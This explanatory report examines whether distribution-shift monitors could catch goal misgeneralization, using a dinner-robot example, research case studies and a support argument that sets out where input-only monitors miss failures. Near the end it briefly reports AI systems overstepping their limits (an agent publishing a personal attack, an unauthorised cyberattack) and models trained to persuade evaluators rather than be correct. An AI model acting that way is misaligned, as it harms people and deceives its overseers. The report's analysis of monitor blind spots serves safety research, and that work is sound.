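# Can distribution-shift monitors catch goal misgeneralization before it causes harm?

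## What is goal misgeneralization, and what does a distribution-shift monitor watch?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not want. A distribution-shift monitor is a program that runs alongside such a system and raises an alarm when the situations it encounters stop resembling its training data. Researchers develop these monitors for driverless cars, drones and aircraft that land by camera, mostly to catch perception errors, and whether they would also catch a wrong goal is a separate question.

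Suppose a company builds a robot to clear up after dinner. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what its camera shows into movements of its arm. The company trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, a program scores them with a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that number. This robot gains a point for each dirty dish it puts in the dishwasher and loses a point for anything else it puts there. It trains in a test kitchen where the dirty dishes are always on the table and nothing else is. After thousands of evenings, the robot clears the table perfectly, and the company starts selling it. This begins *deployment*, the period when real users put the system to work.

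In the first week, a customer sets the table for guests with clean, hand-painted porcelain. The robot loads it into the dishwasher quickly and without chipping a cup, and the hot wash strips the paint. The robot does not pick up a dirty mug on the sofa.

The *intended goal* was to wash dirty dishes. The robot's behaviour fits a different goal: to put whatever is on the table into the dishwasher. In the test kitchen the two goals earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the term *proxy goal* for a goal like the second, which leads to similar behaviour in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. The reward was correct and would have penalised the robot for loading the porcelain, but that situation never arose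 in training.

### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal account of what it means for a neural network to have a goal. It compares two explanations of a recorded run of behaviour, written τ. The first is that the run comes from an agent maximizing some reward function, and the second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule with no aim. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives the probability of the run under the first explanation, p_agt(τ), and averaging over the possible devices gives its probability under the second, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), which means that its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a device.

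Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widen the definition to systems trained by other methods and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. They do not require that the network contain any inner representation of a goal. In this literature, a "goal" is a description of behaviour, and more than one description may fit. The robot may be clearing the table, or clearing any flat surface at waist height, and observing its mistakes for a week would not settle which.

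The description can still be useful, because behaviour outside training is sometimes very orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often neither of them its training target, and recorded which one it reached first. Nothing in training determined the choice, yet a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. This is evidence that agents in unfamiliar surroundings don't simply act at random, though it comes from toy mazes and doesn't show how often large systems acquire wrong goals.

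In a *capability failure*, an agent's skills stop working. Our robot would suffer one if a dim lamp left it unable to find the edge of a plate. Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner just as skilfully, even though it could observe its own reward. It scored much less than zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

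Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that has kept them can steer the world into states that nobody would reach through mistakes alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the contrast to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who in 2018 called the first kind of failure benign and the second malign. A lorry that loses its skills on a motorway can still kill people, so the claim is best read as being about how bad each kind can get, not about every case. The second kind is also harder to notice. A robot frozen in front of a chair prompts a call to customer service, while one that steadily loads porcelain looks as if it is doing its job until the wash is over.

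A third cause of unwanted behaviour is a reward that encourages it. If the company had given a point for *every* object in the dishwasher, the robot would have earned points for loading clean porcelain, and more training would only have made it better at that. This is usually called specification gaming or goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, which leaves several goals that fit the training data equally well. A wrong reward can produce bad behaviour even in the test kitchen, where there is no shift for a monitor to detect.

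In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a wrong reward or from goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in the same system. Shah and colleagues also leave open which fault explains one of their own examples, in which InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The reward was wrong if the people rating the model's answers had rewarded that kind of helpfulness. But if they had hardly ever rated such questions, the model may have learned to be informative and applied that goal where nobody wanted it to.

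### What can shift

Here, a distribution describes which situations occur and how often. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution, and an input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training one. Situations can vary without any distribution shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene changes constantly, but the process that generates it stays the same. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, that is a shift.

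Four kinds of shift matter for what follows.

- **Changed appearance.** The same things look different, as when engineers train a vision system on daytime images and the owner uses it at night. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define this *covariate shift* in symbols: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the right label for a given input, stays as it was.
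- **New kinds of object.** Something turns up that training never included, such as a hearing aid left beside a dinner plate.
- **Changed dynamics.** The same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. A car whose tyres have lost their grip brakes as before and stops later.
- **Changed proportions.** Every situation is one that could have occurred in training, but the mix is different. Imagine that clean plates had stood on the test kitchen's table one evening in a thousand, and that they stand on a customer's table every other evening.

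Names for types of distribution shift can mean different things in different fields. "Semantic shift" means new classes of object to image-recognition researchers and changed dynamics to many who work on agents, so plain names are less likely to be misread.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the case where the proportions of situations change between training and deployment. They sort situations by whether the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. Let α be the share of such goal-separating situations in training and β their share in deployment, with α smaller than β. The worrying combination is α near zero and β near one. If scores in each situation range from 0 to 1, a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere has an average training score at most α below the best possible. In the kitchen example that gap is at most a thousandth, which is so small that training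 may never correct it.

A monitor has access only to sensor data, so it can miss changes that cancel out in that data. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera, so right looks like left. The camera shows "left" 70 percent of the time in both periods, so the distribution of images, taken alone, is the same. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored.

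### The parts of a monitor

Any shift monitor has a signal, a score, a threshold and a response. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a simple one that measures the distance between operational data and training data and raises an alert when that distance passes a limit.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions (weather, speed, position), monitors that compare inputs with the training data, and monitors that examine the model's internal states or outputs for signs that it is about to be wrong. Only the second kind are distribution-shift monitors in the strict sense. Dario and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since models handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail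 on some familiar ones.

The score is a number computed from the signal. It might be the distance from the current image to the nearest training images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reviews another design, in which a second network learns during training to predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is then the gap between the predicted and actual next states. The threshold is the score above which the alarm goes off. Someone has to choose it, and the choice involves a trade-off, which the numbers below illustrate.

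The response is what happens next. For example, a human takes over, a driverless car parks at the roadside, or the robot puts down the cup and messages its owner. The response needs careful planning because a fallback may not work in every situation. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone whose fallback is to land immediately, which doesn't help if it is above trees or a road.

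### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Here are nine invented evenings with the dinner robot. An evening is harmful if the robot loads something it should have left alone.

| Evening | Harmful? | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday cake on the table | Yes | 0.85 |
| Clean hand-painted porcelain | Yes | 0.70 |
| Hearing aid beside a dirty plate | Yes | 0.55 |
| Clean everyday plates | Yes | 0.30 |
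| Dirty dishes by candlelight | No | 0.80 |
| Dirty dishes on a new tablecloth | No | 0.60 |
| Dirty dishes after a large dinner | No | 0.40 |
| Dirty dishes, Tuesday | No | 0.20 |
| Dirty dishes, Monday | No | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the alarm goes off on three of the four harmful evenings, so *recall*, the share of bad cases flagged, is 75 percent. It also goes off on two of the five harmless evenings, so the *false-positive rate*, the share of good cases flagged by mistake, is 40 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false-positive rate to 20 percent and recall to 50 percent. To catch every harmful evening, the owner would have to lower the threshold to 0.25 and accept alarms on 60 percent of the harmless ones.

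*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Four harmful and five harmless evenings make twenty pairs, and the harmful evening scores higher in fourteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.70.

The AUROC also depends on which evenings count as bad. If any evening that differed from the test kitchen counts, the candlelit evening and the one with the new tablecloth join the four harmful ones, leaving three ordinary evenings. The shifted evening scores higher in seventeen of the eighteen pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. The same detector, with the same scores, is much better at spotting novelty than harm. Nasvytis and colleagues count environments they altered as the bad cases, so their AUROC measures how well a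 detector spots novelty. A detector can do well on that measure and still be mediocre at detecting harm. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to state a requirement as a particular false-positive rate at a particular recall.

Whether a shift monitor can catch goal misgeneralization before it causes harm depends partly on whether its alarm fires on the right cases. In the dishwasher example, the clean everyday plates are the worrying case, because on camera they look almost the same as the training scene. The alarm must also fire in time. The porcelain is safe until the hot water starts, so the detection delay, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, must be short enough for someone to open the door first.

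The owner also has to believe the alarm and act on it. Suppose one evening in a hundred is harmful and the owner has picked the stricter threshold of 0.65. Over ten thousand evenings, the monitor would raise 50 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, or about forty false alarms for every true one. Most owners would have switched it off long before the porcelain came out.

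## What changed in the documented cases, and could anyone have seen it?

Most of the experimental evidence on goal misgeneralization comes from two sets of experiments published in 2022 and a few later studies that repeat or vary them. Nearly all take place in small game worlds, where the experimenters know exactly what differed between training and test. In some cases, a single image was enough to show the difference. In others, any one image could have come from training, and only the mix of images was new. In the rest, there was nothing to detect until the agent had acted.

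### The coin and the cheese

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, during training, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels. In those levels the agent still dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end.

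Several proxy goals would explain this, such as moving right or moving to the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right". The training method uses an *actor*, which picks the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Unlike the actor, the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to it. Checking those estimates would therefore not have revealed that the agent had missed its target.

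A monitor could in principle have caught the moved coin from one test image, because no training image showed a coin in the open with no wall beside it. Such an image lies outside the *training support*, the set of inputs that could have occurred in training. But moving the coin alters only a few pixels. In their slides on the experiment, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the agent's view, which alters nearly every pixel. A monitor that measured only how much the picture had changed would therefore react more strongly to the capability failure, which is easier to notice anyway. Later researchers tested actual detectors on CoinRun.

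When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often, and randomising more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of randomised levels. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for it wherever it was in the test levels.

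That result is awkward for a shift monitor. A coin halfway along the level is outside the training support of these agents, and also of agents trained with the coin always at the very end. A monitor that compares images with training data should raise the alarm for both, but only the agents trained with the fixed coin are about to do something wrong.

The agent needed more varied training in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when it appeared elsewhere the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner. Performance improved as they enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Here too, the change was visible in a single image of the maze.

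### The gem that was barely there

The same team also trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then offered it two new objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. If the designers meant it to collect lines, the gem is the wrong choice. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the only route to the gem led through the line.

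The two new objects are obvious on a full-size screen, but the agent received the picture shrunk from 512 to 64 pixels a side. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the shrinking completely removed the line in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. This weakens the original result, since the agent often had no red line to choose. A monitor that received the same shrunken picture would also have had only a few coloured pixels to work with, or none.

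Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with tiny mazes and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line.

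The proposed explanation depends on how the network receives a picture and has little to do with colour as people experience it. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, and which of the two an agent came to rely on seems to have been arbitrary. Saying that an agent "prefers colour to shape" therefore describes it in terms that are too human. Nor is this a general rule, since shape drove the choices of Brown and Young's maze agents more strongly than colour did.

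All 100 agents had the same kind of training and took the same test. A monitor that receives only the inputs would give a test image about the same score for every agent, even though some agents went for the gem and others for the line. Other preferences were rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

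### Too many keys, too few unknowns

In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the ratio of keys to chests changes between training and testing, but the game looks the same. The agent collects keys, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

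A monitor that counted the objects on the board would have detected the change from the first image, because no training board ever held more keys than chests. This was true even late in an episode, since opening each chest used up a key. Checking for unfamiliar objects would have missed the change because every object was familiar.

Shah and colleagues found a comparable case in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. These examples stood in for training data, and each had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it tended to ask a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. This behaviour fits a proxy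 goal of asking the user at least one question, even though the instructions at the top of the prompt called for the result as soon as all values were known.

One line of code can detect an expression with no unknowns. But a rule that flagged every expression without exactly two unknowns would also have flagged those with one or three, which the model handled correctly.

### Familiar situations in a new mix

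In the cases so far, the test situations could not have occurred in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied situations that do occur in training, but rarely. They built three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; and in the third, chests usually outnumbered keys. They varied how many training levels distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, between one in 100,000 and one in ten, and tested the agents only on such levels.

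With standard training, the agents in the corner game and the keys game kept pursuing the proxy goal until goal-separating levels made up about 10 percent of training. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

These results also limit what a check on single inputs can achieve. Suppose the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes but is away from it in every maze after deployment. A monitor that tracked the cheese's position could detect the change quickly, because two such mazes in a row would occur only once in 10,000 pairs during training. But someone would have to know to track that feature of the maze rather than any other, and a designer who knew that could have added more of those mazes to the training set.

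Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate that remedy. Their training methods look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those levels more often. In the corner game, all the versions they tried prevented the failure when 1 percent of the underlying levels distinguished between the goals. When such levels are rarer or absent, an algorithm that can only replay levels it has already encountered has few or none of them to train on.

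InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store may belong in this group. The question's topic is clear from its wording, but how unusual the question was depends on how many like it the raters had scored, and Shah and colleagues could only guess at that number.

It is also unclear what the raters would have rewarded. Their instructions put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and one InstructGPT author guessed that some, but not all, of them would have preferred the harmful answer. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that accompanied Shah and colleagues' paper, suggests asking what the raters would have done if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the case is goal misgeneralization; otherwise it is specification gaming. According to the post, this sort of question should become harder to settle as systems become more complicated.

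### Changes that come from the agent's own acts

An agent can also cause the shift through its own actions. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent moves around a board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time it collides with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

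Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the extreme proxy of always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

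Boards without monsters were rare in training but probably did occur, so a long run of them is a better warning sign than a single one. A step counter would be a simpler check. Training never went past step 25, so the counter would have raised an alarm at step 26, before the agent had missed many apples. But for the agents trained on 100-step episodes, the same rule would raise a false alarm at step 101 of every longer episode.

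In Shah and colleagues' tree game, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops. New trees appear faster when more are left standing. With *n* trees on a board that holds at most ten, the chance of a new one is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

That comes to 30 percent with ten trees, about 9 percent with a single tree, and one in a million with none.

This game has no separate test phase, because the agent learns while it acts and everything it has experienced so far counts as training. At first the agent is clumsy, the boards stay full of trees, and getting better at chopping always raises its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" therefore get the same feedback. Then the agent becomes skilled enough to clear most of the boards. Its reward collapses and stays near zero for a long time, until it learns to leave the last few trees alone. Eventually it keeps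 six to nine trees standing on most boards. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and none grew back.

One reader objected in the comments under the forum post that the tree agent succeeds, since a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it. That is a fair description of the version in which the trees come back, but when they don't, the agent learns too late for the lesson to be useful.

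The version without regrowth illustrates *time to harm*, the number of steps between a change and the first irreversible damage. The trees disappear one at a time, and the damage becomes permanent when the last one falls. A monitor that compared each board with the full boards of the early period could raise an alarm while several trees were still standing. But if it kept adding recent boards to its reference data as the agent learned, boards with few trees might come to count as normal before the last tree fell.

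The sphere-visiting agent that followed a misleading partner is harder for a monitor to catch. The correct order changes at random between episodes, so a partner heading to the wrong sphere can look just like one heading to the right sphere. The first clear evidence is the penalty the agent receives on entering a wrong sphere. An alarm at that point would have come after a little harm, but it could still have prevented most of the harm, since many more penalties followed.

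A monitor could have used the running score that the agent observed. A home robot or an office assistant would often have no such score, so its monitor could detect a problem only after someone complained.

### How common is it?

Researchers built most of these cases to show the failure, so the cases don't reveal how often it happens. Shah and colleagues make this point about their own examples and call for systematic estimates. They count two cases as found "in the wild": the sphere-visiting agent, which another team had trained for a different study, and InstructGPT, which may not qualify.

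*More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how much work the other examples took. In the monster game, the agent at first ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. The tree game was originally more complicated, and the agent usually failed to learn at all. The expression evaluator worked immediately, but many other ideas failed. For example, the team suspected that a language model that had been summarising news might invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the behaviour just looked strange, and the team couldn't attribute a coherent goal to the model.

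In the discussion, one team member agreed that systems at the time did not stay competent in unusual circumstances by default, but expected this to change as systems became more general.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found that every known example of goal misgeneralization came from a demonstration and that none had caused real-world harm. Hadshar calls the evidence weak, which is striking given how common distribution shift is. One possible explanation in the review is that AI systems were not yet goal-directed enough for the problem to appear. Hadshar also notes that it is often hard to tell whether a system has learned the wrong goal or lost a skill.

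Langosco and colleagues tested whether their comparison of agents and devices could distinguish pursuit of a goal from a loss of skill. They scripted several kinds of path across a small grid and calculated the probability that each came from an agent. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that reliably headed to the goal's former location and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. It was also 0.9999 for a path to the correct goal, so the measure can detect that a system is pursuing a goal but can't show whether the goal is the right one. They add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

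Medical image classifiers come closer to practical use. Shah and colleagues list a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that picked up on which hospital an X-ray came from. Hadshar points out that a system like the skin-lesion classifier also fails at detecting tumours, which makes it look like an ordinary capability failure, though it could also be described as competent at finding rulers.

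The standard examples have hardly changed since that review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin agent, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) bases its short account of the subject on the 2022 papers and a 2025 study of training methods. Confirmed cases of real-world harm are still hard to find.

Deployed systems have still caused harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of them probably from real use, and Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. To classify any of these as goal misgeneralization, someone would have to show that the training reward was correct. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) blames the reward itself for one prominent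 incident, an AI model's unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face. Baum argues that reward optimization penalises only the violations that an imperfect monitor detects.

Other cases may have gone unrecognised. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and looks for them in how users respond.

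### The cases by visibility

The table groups the cases by where the difference could have been detected. Experimenters chose most of these differences, so the size of each group doesn't indicate how often a monitor would face that kind of case in practice.

| Case | What differed from training | Where the difference was visible | Built or found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin away from the end wall | Single image, in a few pixels | Built |
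| Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere in the maze | Single image | Built |
| Yellow gem and red line | Two new objects | Single image, if shrinking had not erased them | Built |
| Keys and chests | More keys than chests | Single image, by counting familiar objects | Built |
| Expression evaluator | No unknown variables | Single input | Built |
| Mazes with rare goal-separating levels | Rare levels became the norm | Only in proportions over many levels | Built |
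| InstructGPT | Harmful questions, possibly rare in training | Probably only in proportions | Found, but may not qualify |
| Monster game | Long stretches without monsters | In proportions, after the agent had destroyed the monsters; also by counting steps | Built |
| Tree game | Fewer and fewer trees | In the results of the agent's own acts | Built |
| Misleading partner | Partner visited spheres in the wrong order | In the results of the agent's own acts, from the first penalty | Found |

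## Must the input change before a wrong goal shows?

In most documented cases, something about the inputs was new before the agent did anything wrong. Under certain conditions this must always be so, and the short argument for why is the strongest argument for shift monitors. It is original to this report rather than a published theorem, though researchers have studied most of its premises separately.

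### The support argument

Take the dinner robot again, and let its *input* be everything the policy receives before it acts: the current picture plus anything in its memory. Call the training support S. The argument makes four assumptions:

- The policy is fixed, so it always responds to the same input in the same way.
- It acts acceptably, by the intended goal, on every input in S.
- Whether an act is acceptable depends only on the act and the input, not on anything hidden.
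- The monitor is a perfect support detector. It raises the alarm on every input outside S and on no others, before the robot acts.

The robot never does anything unacceptable on an input in S, so its first unacceptable act must come on an input outside S. The detector raises the alarm on that input, so the alarm comes no later than the act. If no training picture could have contained a clean painted cup, the alarm goes off when the camera first shows one.

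This argument is attractive because nobody has to guess the proxy goal in advance. It also covers lost skills, since it doesn't depend on why the act was wrong. But it guarantees only recall and puts no limit on false alarms. A new tablecloth, for example, also lies outside S and would set off the monitor. The alarm may also come at the same instant as the wrong act, which is too late for an owner in another room to step in.

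The assumption of a fixed policy is easy to check, but the others need more care. If the robot keeps learning after the sale, it may start to respond differently to familiar inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Conflicts that training already contained

Designers have good reason to doubt that a policy acts acceptably on every input in S, because rare conflicts between the goals barely lower the average training score. As before, α and β are the shares of goal-separating levels in training and deployment, and scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and scores more than βC below the best there, where C measures how much pursuing the proxy goal can lower the score in a goal-separating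 level.

With α and ε both at 0.01, β at 1 and C at 0.8, that policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. If the deployment levels are the same kind as the rare training levels, they all lie in S, so a perfect support detector never raises an alarm. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. However, the team's maze agents did fail in this way.

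*Minimax regret* training, which the same team tried in its mazes, could supply the missing assumption. It aims for the policy whose worst shortfall in any level is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of that ideal scores within ε of the best under any mix of the levels. A mix can consist of a single level, so the guarantee also holds for each level separately, which is close to what the support argument needs.

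The proof assumes a correct reward even in the rare levels, and the practical algorithms can fall short of the ideal when such levels are very rare or absent. If they are absent, a support detector could help, because a level that separates the goals would be new. In theory, minimax regret training covers the situations inside S, and the monitor covers those outside.

### Same picture, different world

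Suppose a customer replaces her everyday plates with a set that looks identical but has a glaze that hot water ruins. The robot's pictures are the same as before, but loading the plates into the dishwasher is now wrong.

Data-stream researchers call a change in the right answer *concept drift*. If the right answers change but the distribution of inputs stays the same, a monitor that receives only inputs can't detect the drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any score such a monitor computes is a function of the input, so if the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of scores. In the paper's tests of this kind of drift in two domains, every indicator changed by exactly zero. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) identifies the same limit. *Challenges in Benchmarking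 Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a partial exception for gradual change. A monitor may be able to follow the intermediate stages, even when the data at the start and the end look alike.

Hidden changes seriously limit shift monitors as protection against harm in general, but they probably matter less for catching goal misgeneralization. A robot with the intended goal would receive the same pictures and ruin the same plates, because it would lack the same information. The agent with the misleading partner was in a similar position until its first penalty, which added something new to its history.

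### Harm that adds up

An act can also be harmless once and damaging when repeated. The robot can rinse one greasy pan into the sink without harm, but the grease from forty pans blocks the drain. The picture of a greasy pan is familiar each evening, so the alarm doesn't go off. The tree-chopping agent also did its damage gradually, one tree at a time.

The support argument holds again if we count the whole history as the input, so that the fortieth pan comes with a record of the previous thirty-nine. But if every training run lasted one evening, any longer history lies outside S, and the monitor raises an alarm every evening from the second onward. Longer training runs don't help much, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With 20 kinds of evening, a 30-day month has 20³⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁹.

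*Norms at a Price* (2026) makes this point about agents in general and concludes that "what is marketed as autonomy is residence off the training support". It also objects to the usual remedies for distribution shift, including detecting the shift and handing over control. These remedies assume that developers can at least roughly sample deployment conditions during training, but an agent's actions partly create the conditions it faces.

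So the designer must choose between a monitor with short inputs, which misses slow damage, and one with long inputs, which treats nearly everything as new. A running count of greasy pans would avoid both problems, but the designer would know to include it only if they had already foreseen the damage to the drain.

### Can anyone build the detector?

The perfect support detector is the most demanding assumption. Almost every picture from a camera is trivially new, because no training picture matches it pixel for pixel. A less strict test counts a picture as new only if it lies outside the *convex hull* of the training pictures, the set of all weighted averages of them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that almost every new picture lies outside even this set.

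For points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, the convex hull of N samples is likely to contain a new sample only if N is larger than about 2^(d/2)/d. With 100 dimensions that is 11 trillion samples, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Even when Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network and kept only 30 of its features, the hull of a million training pictures contained only about 1 percent of the test pictures.

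Image classifiers still handle such test pictures well. The pictures come from the same source as the training data, so they are inside the support even though they are outside the hull. An alarm based on the hull would go off almost constantly, so it would provide almost no information. A useful detector has to estimate from a finite sample which pictures that source *could* have produced.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a model that estimates how probable each input is, then flag the improbable ones. But models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to estimation error, since a correct model would give house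 numbers a probability of zero. They show that detection is perfect if the model is exact and the two distributions' supports don't overlap, meaning that no input could come from both.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, any score computed from one input at a time does no better than guessing at detecting some shifted distribution, even if the designer knows the training distribution exactly. Suppose training shows six pictures equally often and deployment shows only one of them. A monitor that scores pictures by their training probability gives every picture the same score in both periods. This example is consistent with the support argument, because the repeated picture is inside S.

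The way data is encoded also partly determines which inputs count as improbable. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* points out that probability densities change when someone re-encodes the data, for instance by recording the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness. But a density of zero stays zero under any smooth, reversible re-encoding, so this objection doesn't apply to a detector that tests only whether an input belongs to S.

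### What learning theory rules out

The remaining difficulty is learning S from examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given only normal training data, gets closer to the performance of the best detector in its family as the data grows. It must do so for every combination of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration. They prove that if all possible distributions are considered, detection isn't learnable by any family of detectors that can tell inputs apart at all. One cause of failure is overlap between normal and abnormal inputs.

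The support argument needs only the easier case, in which the two never overlap. Detection can still be unlearnable there. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of detectors that meets three conditions:

- For every input, some detector in the family would flag it.
- Some detector in the family accepts infinitely many inputs as normal.
- The family has a finite *VC dimension*, which means that there is a limit to how many points it can sort in every possible way.

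Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size typically have a finite VC dimension, which in conventional machine learning normally makes a task learnable.

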